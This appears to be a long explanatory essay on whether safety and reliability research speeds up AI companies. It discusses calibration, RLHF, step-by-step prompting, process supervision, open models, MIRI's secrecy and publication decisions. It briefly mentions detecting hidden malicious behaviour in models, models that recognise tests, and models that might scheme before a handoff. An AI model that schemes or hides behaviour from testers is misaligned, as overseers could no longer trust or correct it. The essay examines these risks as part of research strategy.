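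A system can also use its confidence without human help. Damani and colleagues had their calibrated model answer each question several times, then took a vote weighted by the confidence it stated for each answer. This was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote. A company could also send only the questions with low-confidence answers to a larger, more expensive model.

Better calibration therefore leaves capabilities unchanged only in a narrow sense. It did not change the accuracy of single answers in Damani and colleagues' experiments. It also doesn't change a model's usefulness if the correction shifts all of the model's confidence figures by the same amount and nobody is misled about the average. But safety researchers mostly want to know which answers to doubt, and knowing that makes the model and checker together more capable.

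The gain in capability depends on how well the user can check the answers. If the user recognises only one in three of the flagged errors, checking all 25 doubtful answers leaves 85 right, no more than if someone who never misses an error had checked 25 at random. Confidence figures therefore help least with safety questions that nobody can test.

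## How much does outside research speed up AI companies?

A method that makes AI better at research brings dangerous AI closer only if companies would otherwise have found it later or not at all. Many safety researchers think outsiders rarely speed companies up in this way, because AI companies already want more reliable systems and can put far more people and money into building them.

### What companies would do anyway

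Paul Christiano argues in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that side effects of safety research usually make up a small part of total progress. At OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that critics often cite in this debate. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly.

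Christiano says that safety researchers are few and aren't trying to speed up AI progress. He has guessed that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects completely, they would speed up progress by less than 1%. Over five years, 1% is about 18 days. Even adding a tenth more capabilities researchers might speed up progress by only 3%, because they would duplicate one another's work and progress also depends on computing power.

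Companies also have a commercial reason to reduce errors. Christiano has pointed out that confident false statements make AI much harder to sell for many uses. Much of the reliability research described so far came from companies, including DeepSeek's self-grading proofs, Google's agent that admits failure and OpenAI's work on why models guess. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says that a model can sustain a long proof only if it can spot and fix its own errors. OpenAI wants to apply this skill to biology and materials science, and is building an automated researcher that can work alone for long periods.

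A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected, however, that if companies would do the work anyway, safety researchers add little by doing it first, so Christiano's work must have been neutral at best. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that one has to compare the good and bad effects of speeding them up.

Suppose a method speeds up AI research by 2%, and companies would have found it themselves six months later. Having it early brings AI forward by 2% of six months, or less than four days. If companies would have taken five years to find it, AI arrives about five weeks sooner. The safety benefit also lasts only until companies would have found the method. If they would have found it before they built dangerous AI, that AI would have had the same protection either way. Safety researchers then gain only extra time to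 build on the method, which they have to weigh against AI arriving sooner.

This is a reason for people who worry about catastrophe to leave commercially attractive work to companies, since safety that customers will pay for needs their help least. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen 2025) calls much alignment work "market-supplied safety" and argues that it speeds up the development of highly capable AI.

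### Whether neglected work escapes the problem

Supporters of research on conceptual reasoning usually say that companies neglect it. Critics reply that three common claims are hard to reconcile: that safety researchers can make good progress on such reasoning, that it overlaps with the abilities companies want, and that companies have already found all the easy improvements. If companies have found them all, the research probably won't achieve much for safety or capabilities; otherwise, outsiders could speed the companies up.

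*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* makes a related argument against Christiano's view. Markets become efficient only when people with the relevant information compete hard to make them so, and this hasn't yet happened in machine learning. Christiano himself has described a large inefficiency. He thinks AI researchers persistently overvalue clever ideas and undervalue spending more on larger models. In his view, people concerned about safety sped up AI mainly by training GPT-3 at OpenAI, which corrected that mistake sooner than it would otherwise have been. They did this deliberately, not as a side effect of safety research, but it still shows that a small group can notice something valuable that a well-funded field has missed.

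A supporter can avoid the three-way conflict by arguing that the research that helps safety does little for capabilities. Better judgement of arguments about superintelligence might not help much in choosing a training method, and companies might ignore it for that reason. The research could then help safety for years without speeding up AI much. In the example above, a method that companies would take five years to find moves AI progress forward by about five weeks if it speeds up research by 2%, but by only two days if it speeds it up by 0.1%. When companies neglect a method, outside work on it is more valuable for safety, but any speedup also lasts longer, so supporters still need evidence that the speedup is small.

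There is also growing evidence that companies work on some things that are difficult to check. OpenAI's model for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and former medallists graded them. According to The Decoder, the model's developers used general-purpose reinforcement learning rather than methods specific to mathematics. Members of the team told Scientific American that the work was a major step towards solving hallucination.

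Experts can agree on whether a proof is valid, and a materials scientist can test a proposed material by making it, but nobody can check a plan for controlling superintelligence in either way. The claim that AI companies neglect epistemic reliability is therefore most plausible for philosophy and long-range strategy, and much weaker for calibration, self-checking and most scientific reasoning.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

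Christiano first wrote about training AI on human judgements in 2015. When he joined OpenAI in 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought such judgements were too expensive for this to be practical. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real human feedback in the first project instead of simulating it, and the project went better than they expected. A larger team finished its first project with language models in 2019, and others at OpenAI then began to use the method in products. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, about five years after the first results.

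Variants of RLHF soon became standard, and all the leading companies were using them by the time *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* was published. The essay warns that RLHF probably won't work on superhuman models, because people won't be able to judge what those models do.

Christiano and his main critic in the comments disagree about what would have happened without the early RLHF work. The critic credits RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. He says that a chatbot that insulted its users might have attracted little investment, and that the only other capabilities-focused lab to have set up its own RLHF training was Anthropic, which many former OpenAI employees had joined. Christiano thinks OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT on examples of good conversations with a very similar effect. He believes the public was mostly reacting to several years of progress it hadn't noticed, and that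 it would have noticed this progress by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

They looked for evidence in two earlier OpenAI models. The company had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that people rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. These comparisons are weak evidence because both models learned from human ratings and may have differed in other ways. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that he considered it commercially unviable. He thought Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but that was another commenter's guess, and a third commenter blamed poor training data.

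They disagreed less about the amounts. The critic estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment, out of his estimate of $200 billion to $500 billion for all AI investment in 2023. Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion figure, and estimated that releasing ChatGPT sped up progress towards powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go to more dangerous research than most AI spending. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which works out to at least four to eight weeks. Christiano would attribute far less to it. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was there, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

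Both estimates are guesses by well-informed people, and they differ by a factor of ten or more. Even the critic estimates only weeks, which is short compared with five years of preparation, though it is a large effect for a few researchers to have.

The safety gain is also hard to measure. Christiano wanted to get simple methods working early so that people could study their failures and build better ones. He thinks the best argument against the value of his work is that most follow-up research didn't succeed on models as small as GPT-3. He had expected methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to produce interesting results with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Safety researchers might have lost little by waiting for companies to develop RLHF, but they couldn't have known that in 2017.

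### "Let's think step by step"

In 2022, a team from the University of Tokyo and Google found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question raised an OpenAI model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from about 10% to 41%. Critics cite this instruction as a warning. Researchers at Google and elsewhere had published related techniques in 2021 and earlier in 2022. Most of the researchers wanted better performance, so this isn't a case of safety research that improved capabilities as a side effect.

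People started using the sentence immediately, since anyone could type it. Researchers then built programs around the models. Some programs had a model write several solutions and took a majority vote, and others had it explore many lines of reasoning and go back to an earlier one when it got stuck. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) attributes the decisive change to OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which learned to explore and correct themselves through reinforcement learning and no longer needed such programs. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, a little over two years after the Tokyo and Google result.

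Reasoning models might have appeared even without the prompt. OpenAI was already training models on school mathematics in 2021. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, told Sequoia Capital that it took years of research, much of which failed, and that OpenAI's leaders kept investing because they were convinced something in this direction had to work. DeepSeek's R1-Zero also suggests this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that it learned to reflect on and verify its work through reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating worked examples. However, DeepSeek still instructed it to reason before answering, so the prompting idea was part of the method.

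The prompt probably made it obvious sooner that training models to reason in writing was worthwhile. Nobody knows how much sooner, but a few months seems more plausible than several years because many groups were working on the same idea. But anyone with access to a model could have made the discovery. Outsiders can't match a company's computing power, but they can find better ways to prompt its models, which is what projects that elicit better conceptual reasoning do.

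### Rewarding correct steps

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) studied how to train a verifier for mathematical solutions. The usual method, outcome supervision, uses only the final answer, so the verifier learns to approve solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. With process supervision, people label each step as correct, incorrect or neutral. OpenAI collected 800,000 of these labels on 75,000 solutions. To get more from each label, it mostly chose solutions that had fooled the current verifier. A smaller experiment suggested this was 2.6 times as efficient as choosing at random.

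The process-trained verifier scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is right. One doubtful step therefore gives the whole solution a low score. For example, a solution with four steps at 98% and one at 20% scores about 0.18. Another model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the verifier chose one. Its choice was correct for 78.2% of the problems, which came from MATH, a set of competition questions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over the outcome-trained verifier at about 8%.

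The advantage also held on recent exam questions that the model could not have seen in training. For each of these questions, every method chose from 100 solutions, and the majority vote took the most common answer.

| Exam | Outcome-trained verifier | Process-trained verifier | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
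| AMC 10 and 12 (competitions) | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All 234 questions | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The two large verifiers were trained on different data, so these results don't isolate the effect of the labels. Process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that changed only the kind of supervision. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind had found little difference between the two methods on easier, grade-school problems.

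Lightman and colleagues considered the method safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse and can follow more easily. They described it as having a "negative alignment tax", meaning that developers who choose the safer method gain performance instead of losing it. But they measured only how often the final answer was right, so their claim about safety rests on argument. A negative alignment tax also amounts to a capabilities externality, and a company would adopt such a method whether or not it cared about safety.

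Other researchers adopted the method within a year. Human labelling was the expensive part, and *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) replaced it with automatic scores, which give each step a percentage instead of marking it right or wrong. *AutoPSV* (2024) uses a verifier to estimate the chance of eventual success after every step and marks an error where the estimate drops sharply, for example from 80% to 20%.

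The reasoning models that followed seem to have used a different approach. OpenAI hasn't published full details of o1, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes its training as rewarding only the final answer. *AlphaOne* (2025) instead places o1 among systems whose developers use a reward model to judge answers, and cites Lightman's work. DeepSeek's case is clearer. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) explains that R1 popularized an approach that scores correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0 without a separate reward model, which makes training much cheaper.

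So companies probably got some of their largest gains from outcome supervision, which Lightman and colleagues had found weaker and less safe. Process supervision may have done very little in those years to speed up AI or make it safer. In late 2025, DeepSeek's proof verifier revived the idea of judging the reasoning, because checking a final answer isn't enough to verify a proof.

The project could also have mattered through the experience its researchers gained. Lightman went on to work on o1, and a TechCrunch article reposted by The Million Dollar Way (2025) says that people consider his mathematics team instrumental to OpenAI's reasoning models. Researchers who spend a year studying how models make mistakes learn things that help with the next project, even if the company drops their method. People worried about acceleration therefore have a reason to care where safety research happens.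 This is much weaker evidence that outside research speeds up AI companies, because a company doesn't gain outside researchers' experience unless it hires them.

None of the three cases began entirely outside the industry. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, which Google owns, did early work on both RLHF and process supervision, and Google researchers did much of the work on step-by-step prompting. They had computing power, unreleased models and colleagues who could put a result into a product. Independent groups usually have none of these, so the cases suggest the upper range of their influence more than the typical level. The step-by-step prompt is the exception, because anyone with access to a model could use it.

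### Developers of open models

Publishing a method may help a leading company's competitors even if the company already knows the method. Suppose a leading company finds a technique in January and keeps it secret, and a developer of open models, which anyone can download and modify, would find it independently in October. If safety researchers publish the technique in April, the open-model developer gets it six months sooner. The critics add that advancing the best open models may be easier than advancing the best closed ones, and could also be quite dangerous.

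Reasoning models spread quickly in this way. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users, which kept others from copying it directly. But in January 2025, about four months after o1 first appeared, DeepSeek released R1 and published its method. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that R1-Zero matched o1 in mathematics and logic. DeepSeek also trained smaller models on R1's reasoning. Other groups then got strong results in mathematics by training on about 1,000 well-chosen examples, and one group used only 817.

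OpenAI published little about o1, so its publications on the model gave open developers no help. That weakens the claim that open developers depend on published safety research. But published data can save them money as well as time. OpenAI released all 800,000 of its step labels, which few universities or small companies could have afforded to collect.

A leading company would probably build the first dangerous AI, so faster progress in open models need not make it arrive sooner. It matters more for how much time that company has to be careful. If its nearest open competitor is four months behind, the company can spend up to four months on safety before the competitor catches up. If a published method cuts the gap to three months, the company loses one of those months. The four-month figure is for one kind of training around the start of 2025, so the gap for today's models could be larger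 or smaller.

Publishing reliability research can also make open models safer. People will use these models whether or not they are reliable, and their developers may lack the staff to find good methods themselves. Published methods for improving calibration or honesty could therefore prevent harm that secret ones would not. The balance between this benefit and the speedup depends on the method. A way to correct a finished model's confidence would do little to help an open developer catch up, whereas a cheaper way to train reasoning would help a lot.

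### What would measure the effect

Citations show that a company's researchers knew of a paper but not what they would have done without it. Estimating the speedup requires knowing how much the paper's method helps and how much later the company would otherwise have found it.

Companies could measure how much a method improves a model by training two models that differ only in that method. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* expresses such improvements as the extra training compute that would produce the same gain. If a reliability method improves a model as much as 10% more training compute would, and a company's training compute triples every year, the method puts the company about a month ahead. That lead mostly disappears if the company would have found the method on its own before building dangerous AI, unless the better model also sped up its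 research in the meantime.

The delay is harder to measure, but companies' internal documents would help. They show when staff first proposed and tested a method, and whether staff had abandoned it before an outside paper appeared. A trusted third party could compare those dates with publication dates for a few dozen safety papers. If companies already had most of the methods, Christiano's view would be right, at least for leading companies. If they often began work within weeks of a paper, critics would have much better evidence than three famous cases.

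Researchers could run a similar check on open models without access to anyone's records, since open developers often publish their training methods. They could compare how long published reliability methods take to appear in those models with how long open developers take to reproduce methods that companies keep secret. For methods aimed at hard-to-check reasoning, they would also need to know whether the method improved AI research.

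## How researchers choose projects and decide what to publish

Researchers have to choose projects before anyone knows how much the results will speed up AI companies. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed one written guide to that choice, the X-Risk Sheet, for people writing safety papers. Eight of its 15 questions are about how the work would make advanced AI safer, six are about how it would affect capabilities, and the last is a place to note doubts.

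Authors write answers to two of the six questions: how the work improves safety more than general capabilities, and how it might hasten capabilities or a catastrophe. For the other four, they tick a box if the answer is yes. Does the work advance tasks that capabilities researchers already study? Does it help with general aims such as prediction, efficiency, planning or research? Does people's skill at the task depend heavily on general cognitive ability or education? Do the safety gains come with, or result from, gains in other capabilities?

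Answering these questions can reveal side effects that have little to do with a paper's main finding. One example sheet covers a set of text adventures for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments in a reasonable time, the team made a popular software library generate text more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika count this as a contribution to capabilities, but a minor one, because other tools already gave a similar speedup. Another sheet covers a method for finding hidden malicious behaviour in models. They note that a very reliable detector could lead armed forces to trust AI more and use it in more weapons.

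The sheet has no pass mark, and authors fill it in themselves. Five of the example sheets, including two on papers that Hendrycks and Mazeika helped write, all conclude that the work favoured safety. On the sheet for a mathematical paper about why AI systems might seek power, the answer to how the work could speed up capabilities is "N/A". An author who wants to publish can usually find a reason to call a side effect small, so the sheet probably works better as a list of questions for a sceptical reviewer. Some critics would also reject its premise, because a project judged to favour safety could still take up time that the slowest safety work needs.

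Measuring a method's effect on capabilities is a better guard against wishful answers. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to check whether a method *can be used* to raise general capabilities, which is a stricter test than whether it did so in their own experiment. In 2022 they suggested using scores such as accuracy on ImageNet or points in Atari video games. A team working on reliability today would also have to record how much computation a model uses, since a method can shorten the model's reasoning without raising its accuracy.

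### Fixed models, tests and prompts

A team that works only on finished models doesn't have to produce a more capable one. Only testing models is more cautious still, because a test doesn't show anyone how to raise the score. But Hendrycks and Mazeika say concrete goals and measures drive nearly all progress in machine learning. An automatically scored test of research judgement would attract capabilities researchers too.

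Critics worry that elicitation methods will spread to other skills and other developers, as "Let's think step by step" did, even though elicitation can look like a cautious choice because it needs no training run. Copying a training method takes chips, data and engineers, whereas a prompt may fit in one sentence. Critics also warn that even a vague description can be enough for others to reproduce a technique. For someone who mainly worries about spread, an expensive training method might therefore be safer to publish than a very good prompt.

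### Sharing and delay

In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski suggests deciding whether to publish information by asking whether its release makes it more or less likely that AI development will go off course. He was answering a colleague who feared that future AI systems would read everything safety researchers publish now. If those systems turn out to be hostile, almost any information might help them. Demski was more worried about mistakes that people and AI systems make together while building better AI, which some published information could prevent. The two could apply this test to the same paper and disagree, because they expect different catastrophes.

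A team can also share a result only with groups it trusts. One safety researcher was urged in an online discussion to contact a team at Anthropic with similar aims, but was unsure whether to give details to a leading AI company at all or to make some progress on alignment first. This choice is difficult because a leading company may be the only place where a method could make dangerous AI safer, and also the place where it would speed up AI the most.

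Delaying publication often helps less than one might expect. In the earlier example, a method speeds up AI research by 2% and companies would otherwise have taken five years to find it, so publishing immediately brings AI forward by about five weeks. Waiting two years reduces this to about three weeks, a gain of two weeks, but other safety researchers go without the method for those two years. Waiting makes more sense if the team uses the time to find out what else the method makes possible.

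### What happened to MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried secrecy for this reason. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), its director, Nate Soares, announced that MIRI would keep most results private unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI was looking for basic concepts for thinking about alignment, and Soares thought it was very hard to predict what else those concepts might lead to.

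Soares described two things a successful alignment theory might resemble. The first was interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that users know how large the error could be. It doesn't make computers faster, and MIRI would want to spread an alignment theory like it as widely as possible. The second was probability theory, which isn't enough by itself to recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. Soares was much less sure that spreading a theory like that widely would do good. He thought it might take five or ten years to learn what ideas would follow from an insight.

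Reliability research could be either kind. Correcting a finished model's confidence resembles interval arithmetic, because it gives a better estimate of an answer's error without changing the answer. Explaining why models rationalise instead of reasoning could be more like probability theory.

Soares also thought secrecy would help the research itself. He and his colleagues had noticed that they shied away from ideas that might advance capabilities, often before working out whether they would. In meetings where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room, researchers reported thinking more freely, though these accounts were only their own impressions. The new rule let them discuss an idea first and assess its dangers before releasing it more widely. Soares acknowledged that the rule had a real drawback, because it would make it harder to work with outsiders who cared about the same problems.

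In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said it was useful that someone had taken this step, since others could learn from the consequences. The consequences were hard to interpret. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether it failed because MIRI carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was flawed. Most of MIRI's other research was still private by default, though it had published some new theories of agents and reasoning.

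MIRI (2024) says it reduced its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and moved towards public awareness and governance in 2023. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon expected policy and communications to take priority over research, but he didn't say whether the 2018 rule still applied.

Secrecy may not have contributed to the failure, but it kept outsiders from examining the work while it was going on, so they couldn't help MIRI find out which of Soares's three explanations was right. No one can tell whether the rule kept a dangerous idea away from AI companies, either.

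The original reason for the rule may also have weakened. Soares pointed out that if powerful AI is close, a basic theory has little time to affect capabilities research. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in late 2023, the majority expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level abilities in every area, in less than ten years. If they are right, secrecy now matters more for methods that companies can use immediately than for the abstract theories it was meant to protect.

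### What secrecy costs

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes. Any reader who works through the math can catch the incorrect penalty in OpenAI's paper on why models guess. If the project were secret, only a few colleagues could check it, and they might share the assumptions that led to the error.

Secrecy also makes it harder for donors to judge what they are paying for. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader who understood that MIRI had withheld most of its work as too dangerous thought this was a poor way to raise money from the public. As a compromise, the reader suggested that MIRI report each secret project's type, the hours spent on it and whether it was still running. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI published no full list of its work and spending because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one at length, not because it feared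 speeding up AI. The employee said MIRI accepted that some donors would give elsewhere as a result.

The employee, speaking personally, considered MIRI's theoretical research on agents a clear success, partly because many of its ideas had become basic to wider discussions of agency. Ideas can only become influential in this way if other people can read them. The employee also said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing but was still the right bet.

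### When many people can publish alone

One team's restraint may not matter if another team finds the same method and releases it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that when any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement, the action happens more often than it should, even if they all want only the common good. This is because the person who acts is the one with the most favourable opinion of the action, and that person is likely to be too optimistic.

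Suppose ten groups have each discovered a method that would do more harm than good if published, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one group publishes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If the groups voted and published only with a majority, the chance of a harmful release would be far below 1%. Giving each group a veto would prevent harmful releases even more reliably but would also block good ones. If the method were beneficial and each group had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, a veto would stop publication 65% of the time. Safety researchers read much of the same material and talk to one another, so their errors are probably correlated, and a vote would help less than this calculation suggests.

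To counter the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends independent action and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support the principle.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes a more technical objection. The mathematical result is correct, but it depends on people who don't ask what they can learn from the inaction of others. For instance, suppose that a method is equally likely to be harmful or safe, and that each group judges correctly 90% of the time. A group that thinks the method safe should be 90% confident. If it then learns that two equally reliable groups examined the method and judged it harmful, the odds become

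harmful : safe = (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9) : (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 9 : 1

The group should now be 90% confident that the method is harmful, and hold back. But secrecy makes this reasoning difficult, because when a method is unpublished, a group may not know whether several others found it and kept quiet, which is a strong reason for restraint, or whether nobody else has thought of it, which is no reason at all. It would therefore help if researchers who keep dangerous results secret told one another privately that they have done so.

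In 2026, one critic of reliability research proposed getting second opinions earlier. People whose work has both safe and dangerous uses would invite a lot of outside criticism, in public unless the idea itself is too dangerous to discuss. They would also register in advance a policy for handling dangerous findings. The critic doesn't say what the policy should contain, but at a minimum it would have to name who decides, which results would stop publication and who could still see the work. Settling this early helps because the team doesn't yet have an exciting result that it wants to publish.

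### What funders and companies have put in writing

A search found no grant call from 2025 or 2026 that excludes or discourages safety projects because they advance capabilities. It also found no rule from those years at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind on how staff should treat safety research that also makes models more capable. The closest thing it found was the Center for AI Safety's public statement that it doesn't pursue safety through general capabilities, which applies only to the organisation's own research. Funders and companies may well have such rules in internal documents.

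In its charter, quoted by Axios in 2018, OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future." The prediction did not include a procedure for deciding what to withhold. OpenAI has since published its labels for individual steps in math solutions but hidden o1's reasoning. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, so outsiders can't judge how much a company worries about safety by what it withholds.

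Some companies might defend capabilities work by saying that a responsible developer needs to stay ahead. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any organisation can count on keeping a large lead over the whole field, and say that even if one could, putting more resources into safety research might reduce the risk more.

Researchers often choose problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability, which makes sense for one person deciding where to add effort. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider this a poor guide for grantmakers, because problems that a whole community abandons as too crowded soon become neglected. Funders face a similar difficulty with side effects on capabilities. One grant for work on research judgement might make no noticeable difference to AI companies, but a funder that makes 50 such grants has to consider their combined effect.

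The search also found no survey of how safety researchers weigh this risk. The most useful question would be whether they have dropped a project or held back a paper because of it. Published work doesn't show such decisions, so nobody knows how common they are.

### Two projects compared

Two imaginary projects show how the same questions can lead to different decisions. The first team tests a finished model on 10,000 questions and finds that answers given at 90% confidence are right only 60% of the time. The team then writes a small program that changes each 90% to 60% and corrects the other confidence levels in the same way.

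The second team builds a training environment from 1,000 safety questions whose answers it knows but hasn't published. For each question, an AI agent sees five proposed experiments, spends a small budget on trial runs and chooses one experiment to run in full. The agent's reward depends on how informative that experiment turns out to be.

The answers below follow the X-Risk Sheet's six questions about capabilities.

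| Question | Correcting confidence | Rewarding research judgement |
|---|---|---|
| How does it help safety more than capabilities? | People learn how far to trust an answer, and the answer stays the same | It helps most where safety researchers can't test a plan directly |
| How might it hasten capabilities? | Companies could leave more answers unchecked | Companies could train agents to choose better experiments |
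| Do capabilities researchers already study the task? | To some extent | Yes, as part of automating research |
| Does it help with general aims? | Slightly, by making answers more informative | Yes, with planning and research |
| Does skill at it depend on general ability in people? | Unclear | Probably |
| Does safety improve through capability? | No | Yes |

The first team can keep its side effects small by correcting the model's confidence levels without changing how they rank its answers, because the model then gets no better at indicating which answers to check first. A company might still use the corrected levels to decide when an agent can continue without review, but it could make the same correction using its own questions. If the team instead added a second model that judged each answer separately, the ranking could change, so the team should report AUROC as well as accuracy.

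The second team could run the paired test suggested earlier for philosophical training, using new questions about safety and about capabilities. Suppose training raises the share of good choices from 40% to 60% on safety questions and from 40% to 55% on capabilities questions. Three-quarters of the safety gain would then have carried over to capabilities. The team might have agreed in advance to keep the environment private if more than half of the gain carried over. But the idea might still spread, because an announcement that the environment works could be enough for a company to build its own from its many finished experiments.

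None of the four views gives much reason to oppose the first project. Critics would probably rather spend the money on another problem, such as models that recognise tests. Hendrycks and Woodside would support the project and want the method published. Demski would presumably see some value in it, since one of his four properties is knowing the limits of one's knowledge. But correcting a model's confidence figures doesn't stop it from rationalising. Greenblatt and Stastny want calibrated AI before a handoff, so they would also have reason to support the project.

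They would disagree about the second project. Critics would turn it down because it would develop research judgement, which AI companies' agents seem to lack. williawa's objection would apply even if the team published nothing, since the trained model might be more likely to scheme. Hendrycks and Woodside would also decline and leave the skill for others to develop.

Demski would probably want to know what the reward measures. Rewarding choices that turn out well favours being right over sounding right, which is what he wants. But if every experiment gives its result within a month, the agent learns to predict short-term results, which he expects AI to become good at anyway. He would also hesitate to share the environment with companies that would ignore the agent's advice.

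Greenblatt and Stastny have the most reason to build it, provided someone has separately established that the model isn't scheming. They would probably focus on safety questions with poor feedback and leave out practice at working in large teams without human help. Publishing it could undermine their plan, because a handoff depends on a careful company having some time before its rivals catch up. They might prefer to share it only with a company preparing for a handoff.

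The paired test could change some of these decisions. If almost none of the gain carried over to capabilities questions, critics who doubt that such a narrow improvement is possible would have an example of one, and Hendrycks and Woodside would have less reason to object. If nearly all of the gain carried over, Greenblatt and Stastny would have little reason to prefer the environment to ordinary progress. Demski might still want the environment, because he also cares how many bad safety plans people would act on without it.
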